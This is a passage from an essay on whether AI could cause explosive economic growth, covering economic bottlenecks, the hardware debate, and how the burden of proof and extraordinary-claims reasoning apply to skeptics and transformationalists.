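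It is also unclear what counts as another researcher. Tadepalli objects to models in which enough first-year students could match a star researcher, and so treats capability separately from the number of AI workers. In the forum discussion of *Rebooting the singularity*, one of the paper's two coauthors argued that copies of a talented engineer could retrain and develop new ideas, while a company that keeps hiring people has to accept weaker candidates. A critic replied that a company staffed entirely by such copies would have all of that engineer's blind spots. Both points are reasonable, and evidence from ordinary research teams can't settle how well thousands of identical AI workers would do.

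### Bottlenecks in the rest of the economy

Hammond's scenario shows why even a successful explosion in AI research might not bring explosive growth. It compares the economy to a pizzeria that gets more efficient as it expands. Eventually people have had enough pizza and want hamburgers, and the pizzeria's discoveries are of limited use for making those. As some goods become cheap, people also spend a larger share of their income on whatever remains hard to improve. Customers in rich cities still pay people to pour coffee, although machines have long been able to do it.

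The pizzeria is a weaker analogy for AI that can do any job, since the same systems could work out how to make hamburgers. The point about spending is stronger. If people insist on getting some services from other people, those services can't grow much faster than the number of people providing them. How much this slows total growth depends on their share of spending, and nobody knows what that share would be with such AI.

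Hammond expects AI to speed up growth, perhaps dramatically, for a while before growth settles down, but not to a sustained 30% a year. This affects the second part of Davidson's product but not the first.

Vinding and the AI researcher Rohin Shah debated a different bottleneck, hardware, in a forum discussion. Vinding thought an explosion would require hardware to grow far faster than it had, at a time when chip improvements were slowing. Shah replied that people could build many more chip factories and mines even if chips improved little, while software kept getting more efficient. He agreed that the long decline in economic growth rates was significant evidence for Vinding's side.

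Vinding gave the example of industrial robots, whose number was growing by about 12% a year. He argued that if robots became the workforce that mattered and innovation per robot kept falling, the economy would grow by no more than 12% a year. Shah thought this growth rate was a poor guide, because people start buying a new technology much faster once it overtakes an old one. Sales of personal computers before they were any good, for example, would have been a poor basis for a forecast. A factory might also produce a skilled robot in days, rather than the twenty years a person takes.

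Vinding answered that machines overtake people gradually, one task at a time. They have been taking over tasks in farming, calculation and manufacturing for decades, and growth has fallen by almost half in that time. He asked why the next tasks should be any different. Shah answered that future AI would quickly automate far more tasks than today's AI does.

The boom in AI chips supports Shah's view that hardware can scale quickly when people want it badly enough. New computing capacity is growing 2.5-fold a year, far faster than Vinding's 12%, although chips in a data center can't do the physical work of robots. Vinding's question about output is still open, because the world economy is growing about 3% a year while this hardware goes into service.

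## Who has to prove what once the reply is made?

Arguments about growth often turn into arguments about who has the burden of proof. The philosophers Pigliucci and Boudry see the same thing in disputes over pseudoscience, where both believers and skeptics often shift the burden to the other side as little more than a rhetorical move.

"Burden of proof" can mean the debating rule that whoever asserts something has to give reasons for it, or, in reasoning about probability, a low prior that the evidence has to overcome. The reply affects a skeptic's position differently in each case.

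### A rule of debate

Lawyers have worked out this rule in the most detail. *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* (Walton and Macagno, 2010) applies their distinctions to ordinary arguments, starting with an example from the legal scholar John Henry Wigmore. A wants M to invest in A's property, and B wants M not to. M will invest only if convinced that it will be profitable. If nobody says anything, M keeps the money, as B wants, so the burden of proof is on A.

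Walton and Macagno distinguish a dispute, in which each side has a thesis to prove, from a dissent, in which only one side has a thesis and the other just needs to cast enough doubt on it. A skeptic who says that the world economy will always grow by a few percent a year has entered a dispute, and the reply gives good reason to think this thesis is false. A skeptic who says only that nobody has given them a good reason to expect an explosion is in a dissent. The reply doesn't weaken their position, because they haven't claimed that steady growth will last.

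But skeptics usually offer arguments, and then they have to defend them. Walton and Macagno illustrate this by extending Wigmore's example. A says that an expert town planner expects property values in the area to rise. B points out that the planner is A's brother-in-law. A admits this but says that many other experts agree. Each remark gives the other side something to answer, but A still has to convince M throughout.

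The reply works much like B's remark about the brother-in-law, which showed that A's evidence was weaker than it looked but not that property values will fall. When a skeptic argues from the record of steady growth, the reply weakens the step from that record to the long-run future. Like A, the skeptic can then find independent support, such as falling birth rates. Even a skeptic who finds none has only lost an argument against an explosion, and nobody has yet given an argument that one will happen.

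People can also shift the burden of proof by how they phrase a question. In an example from Walton's *Burden of Proof* (1988), a member of parliament asks why the government has made "savage and unacceptable" cutbacks. The government answers that it is retraining employees and proceeding humanely, without disputing that description. "What do you think will replace steady growth?" is a similar question. A skeptic who answers it directly may seem to grant that something will replace steady growth within the period under discussion, but a limit 8,200 years away doesn't imply that.

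### Withholding belief and giving low odds

The psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford doubt that the legal idea of a burden of proof belongs in ordinary discussion. A court has to reach a decision, so it needs a threshold that the evidence either meets or doesn't. In a discussion, people often just want to know how much more or less confident to be, and no particular threshold matters. Walton and Macagno answer that we still can't judge whether someone's arguments are relevant until we know what they are trying to prove.

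Both points seem right, but Hahn and Oaksford's matters more for forecasts, because a skeptic can't defend a low probability by saying that they assert nothing. Giving an explosion this century a 1% chance means being 99% confident that it won't happen, which is a strong claim about the next 74 years. Someone with no view wouldn't bet at those odds. A skeptic in a dissent can fairly say that the other side hasn't convinced them, but they need further reasons to justify 1%.

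Thorstad argues that the singularity hypothesis is false, rather than merely withholding belief in it. He thinks its falsity "should be uncontroversial", though he allows that others may disagree.

A threshold does matter when someone has to act. Suppose a government could spend $C$ on preparations that would prevent a loss of $L$ if growth exploded. If $p$ is the probability of an explosion, preparing is worthwhile on average when

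$$p > \frac{C}{L}$$

If preparations cost $1 billion and would prevent a loss of $100 billion, the threshold is 1%. An official who puts the chance at 5% should prepare, even though they think an explosion is very unlikely. Waiting for proof is also a decision, just as M makes a decision by keeping the money. Pigliucci and Boudry suggest making the burden of proof more precise with Bayesian decision theory, which combines probabilities with costs like these.

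### What counts as an extraordinary claim?

The maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence concerns the other kind of burden. The astronomer Carl Sagan popularized it in 1979 while discussing levitation, visits by alien spacecraft and other alleged paranormal events. Deming (2016) points out in *Do Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence?* that Sagan never defined "extraordinary". Marcello Truzzi, who had proposed a similar maxim a few years earlier, defined it as "unexpected", but people expect different things. Deming finds clearer definitions in the earlier writers Pierre-Simon Laplace and David Hume.

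For Laplace, an event is extraordinary if it belongs to a class with very few members. His example is an urn with a million balls, only one of them black. Suppose a witness who is right 999 times out of 1,000 reports that someone has drawn the black ball. The prior odds are 1 to 999,999 and the report has a Bayes factor of 999, so the chance that the ball was black is only about 1 in 1,000.

Now suppose every ball has a different number and the same witness reports number 417,306. This draw was just as improbable, but we should believe the witness, because a mistaken witness could easily say "black" but would almost never say "417,306". So the evidence an improbable claim needs may be easy to get, depending on how often people would make the claim if it were false.

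People predict upheaval in every age. One reader of Karnofsky's essay on the burden of proof mentioned the many religious groups that have expected some unseen force to sweep society away. Karnofsky accepted the comparison, and he thinks the key question for such claims is whether the arguments are better, or the people making them more trustworthy, than usual. He is less worried about the record of AI forecasts. He thinks expectations were probably too high between 1956 and 1973, but that there haven't been many separate waves of exaggerated forecasts of transformative AI.

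Deming reads Hume's definition as stricter than Laplace's. A claim is extraordinary only if there is massive evidence for its exact opposite. Hume's example is a piece of lead that stays in the air when released. If people had seen lead fall a million times, Deming says, it would take a million and one observations to establish that it floats. But a claim that is merely new isn't extraordinary. Before anyone had built an airplane, millions of falling stones were not evidence that airplanes couldn't fly, because stones don't have engines or wings.

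By this standard, growth of 30% a year would be extraordinary in a world economy that depended on human workers, which has always grown far more slowly, but merely new in one where machines did all the work and built more machines, because nobody has observed such an economy. This distinction is a better defense against the maxim than the reply is, and it doesn't depend on any limit to growth.

However, Deming's standard makes it too easy to dismiss past evidence. He argues that earlier failures stop counting against a claim if even one condition has changed, so the inventor of a perpetual-motion machine could discount every previous failure by adding a gear. It makes more sense to weight past cases by how closely they resemble the new one, and economists disagree about how closely an automated economy would resemble ours. Counting observations can also require too much evidence, because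 one well-measured year of 30% growth would show that such growth is possible, however many years of 3% growth came before it.

### Is the reply empty?

One reader of *This Can't Go On* complained that it predicts the economy will get much bigger, get much smaller, stay about the same or do something else. The reader argued that this covers nearly every possibility, so it can't be much evidence for anything. A prediction that comes true whatever happens has a Bayes factor of 1.

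The complaint is fair about the list itself. An economy still growing by 2% a year in 10,000 years would refute the premise behind the list, but the premise rules out almost nothing for this century.

Platt (1965) and Karnofsky start from much the same premise but expect nearly opposite things, so the premise settles little. Platt, a biophysicist at the University of Chicago, argued that changes in travel, communications and weapons couldn't possibly continue at their 1965 rates for as long as the time since the Renaissance. He concluded that many of them would reach limits rather soon and that these parts of society would become much more stable. Airliners are no faster today than they were in 1965, though computers have improved enormously. Karnofsky relies instead on a long record of accelerating growth.

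Karnofsky can answer that he never meant the reply as a forecast. He describes even the extrapolation of past acceleration as a perspective on the burden of proof rather than his main forecast. An argument can be useful because it removes a bad reason for a belief. Suppose you leave your coat at home because the thermometer reads 25 degrees, and then find out that it is stuck. You now have a reason to ignore the thermometer, but you still don't know the temperature. You should go back to what you would have believed from the season and the weather report, which needn't be a 50% chance of frost.

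In the same way, the reply removes one reason for a very low probability, the belief that steady growth is permanent, but leaves the skeptic's other reasons as they were. Another reader of Karnofsky's essay made a similar point, agreeing that it is wrong to assume growth will continue like this forever, but thought any other conclusion equally unjustified.

### Thorstad's demand and Karnofsky's warning

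Thorstad's demand for "many excellent reasons" makes the most sense given how long the growth would have to last. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each doubling of intelligence has a 90% chance of coming quickly enough if the previous ones did. A thousandfold rise takes ten doublings, and the chance that all ten come quickly enough is about 35%. A millionfold rise takes twenty, which lowers the chance to about 12%. Early successes might make later ones more likely, but evidence about the first doubling can't simply replace evidence about the fifteenth.

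Thorstad finds this mistake in David Chalmers's argument that more intelligent designers always produce proportionally more intelligent systems. Chalmers's evidence was that Alan Turing, though only somewhat more able than an average person, designed a computer, while the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad objects that this is a single case from the earliest days of computing, before researchers had made the easy discoveries. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much less able to design a computer.

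Thorstad himself risks double counting, however. He presents the maxim as the first of five reasons for doubt. The others are that ideas get harder to find, that bottlenecks slow growth, that resources and physical laws limit it, and that large increases in computing power bring only modest gains in intelligence. If rapid growth has a low prior because it usually slows down, and it usually slows down because of scarce ideas and bottlenecks, then a skeptic shouldn't lower the probability again for those same causes. These reasons strengthen the case only if they show that AI is no exception to the usual pattern. Thorstad does argue this, for example by pointing to the growing effort it takes to improve computer chips.

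Karnofsky warns against doubts that are too general. Some people demand overwhelming evidence before they will believe that a cause is hugely important, or believe any claim that lacks expert consensus or just sounds wild. He writes that some people will presumably live in the most important century, and that we should be suspicious of any way of reasoning that would reliably lead them to conclude that they don't.

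A skeptic can answer that such reasoning would nearly always be right. If people in each of 1,000 centuries concluded that theirs wasn't the most important, people in 999 of them would be correct. People can also reasonably doubt something true. Deming imagines someone who has always lived in the tropics and hears for the first time that water can turn solid. They would think this violated the laws of nature.

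But that person could question more travelers or go somewhere cold. They would be unreasonable only if they had decided in advance to ignore every report of something strange. Karnofsky's warning is strongest against this kind of skeptic. He adds that we shouldn't count on having overwhelming evidence when we need it. If growth took off within a few years, for example, the evidence might stay ambiguous until it was too late to prepare.

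A skeptic can accept this warning and still start with a low prior, as long as they let evidence change it. Thorstad invited defenders to find a plausible measure related to intelligence that had consistently grown exponentially, and wrote in 2024 that nobody had. METR's measure of task length is now a serious candidate, since it has been rising exponentially. Thorstad could still question whether it measures intelligence or whether the trend will last, but a skeptic who asked for such a measure should give it some weight.

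### What each side owes

Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, consider how much each side has to defend. They call people who expect AI to transform society "transformationalists" and their opponents "skeptics". Strong transformationalists think the change is inevitable, while weak ones think it is only likely. Weak skeptics make long-term predictions of their own, and strong skeptics doubt that anyone can make meaningful ones.

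Fisher and Severini put a heavy burden of proof on transformationalists. In their view, anyone who says that human-level AI is near must show that intelligence can exist without biology and that we could recognize it. They must also give good reasons to think that the historical process stays much the same over the long term and that technology will keep progressing exponentially.

This list applies better to Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist, than to Karnofsky. Kurzweil accepts that each technology eventually levels off, but argues that new ones keep taking over, so progress as a whole stays exponential. Karnofsky's reply begins by denying that present growth can continue. Davidson's argument for explosive growth also depends on a change, in which output can once again create workers. Karnofsky and Davidson therefore have to defend the mechanism that would cause the change, but don't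 have to show that history will continue as before.

Fisher and Severini also criticize skeptics' methods. Theodore Modis, a longtime critic of Kurzweil, models growth with S-curves, which rise steeply and then level off. In 2005 he used one to predict that internet use would stabilize at around 72%. In the United States it has since reached about 92%. Modis hadn't meant the figure as a firm forecast, but the case shows that a skeptic who expects growth to level off needs a reason for setting the ceiling at a particular level.

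The burden also depends on exactly what someone claims:

| Claim | What the person needs to support it |
|---|---|
| Growth will explode someday | A mechanism |
| Growth will probably explode by 2100 | A mechanism, and evidence that it will work soon enough |
| Growth will probably stay near 2% until 2100 | A reason to expect neither a marked slowdown nor an explosion |
| Growth will probably slow by 2100 | A cause of slowing that will act before then |
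| An explosion by 2100 has less than a 1% chance | Strong reasons to think that the proposed mechanism will fail or come later |
| Nobody has made a convincing case for an explosion | Answers to the cases people have made |

Identifying a mechanism for a singularity doesn't establish when it would happen. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) shows this with a model of self-improving AI in which progress explodes if the returns to research exceed a break-even value. In the simplest version, without random shocks, the time until the explosion follows the same formula as for a hyperbolic economy, with $\varepsilon$, the amount by which the returns exceed break-even, in place of $b$. If progress is 50% a year, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.5 gives an explosion in 4 years, 0.05 gives 40 years and 0.005 gives 400. One estimate cited in the paper puts the returns between 0.727 and 2.094, a range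 that includes the break-even value of 1.

Even if we knew that returns were above 1, they could be only slightly above it. The chance of waiting longer than $t$ years then falls only in proportion to $1/t$ when $t$ is large, so the average wait is infinite, even though an explosion is certain and could well come soon. Someone who predicts an explosion by 2100 therefore needs evidence both that the mechanism works and that returns are well above 1.

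A skeptic's burden of proof also depends on the date. To argue against a singularity by 2030, they can rely largely on the growth record, because the economy would have to change extremely fast to prove them wrong. To argue against one by 2100, they also have to explain why machines won't replace most human workers in the next 74 years, or why growth would stay slow if they did.
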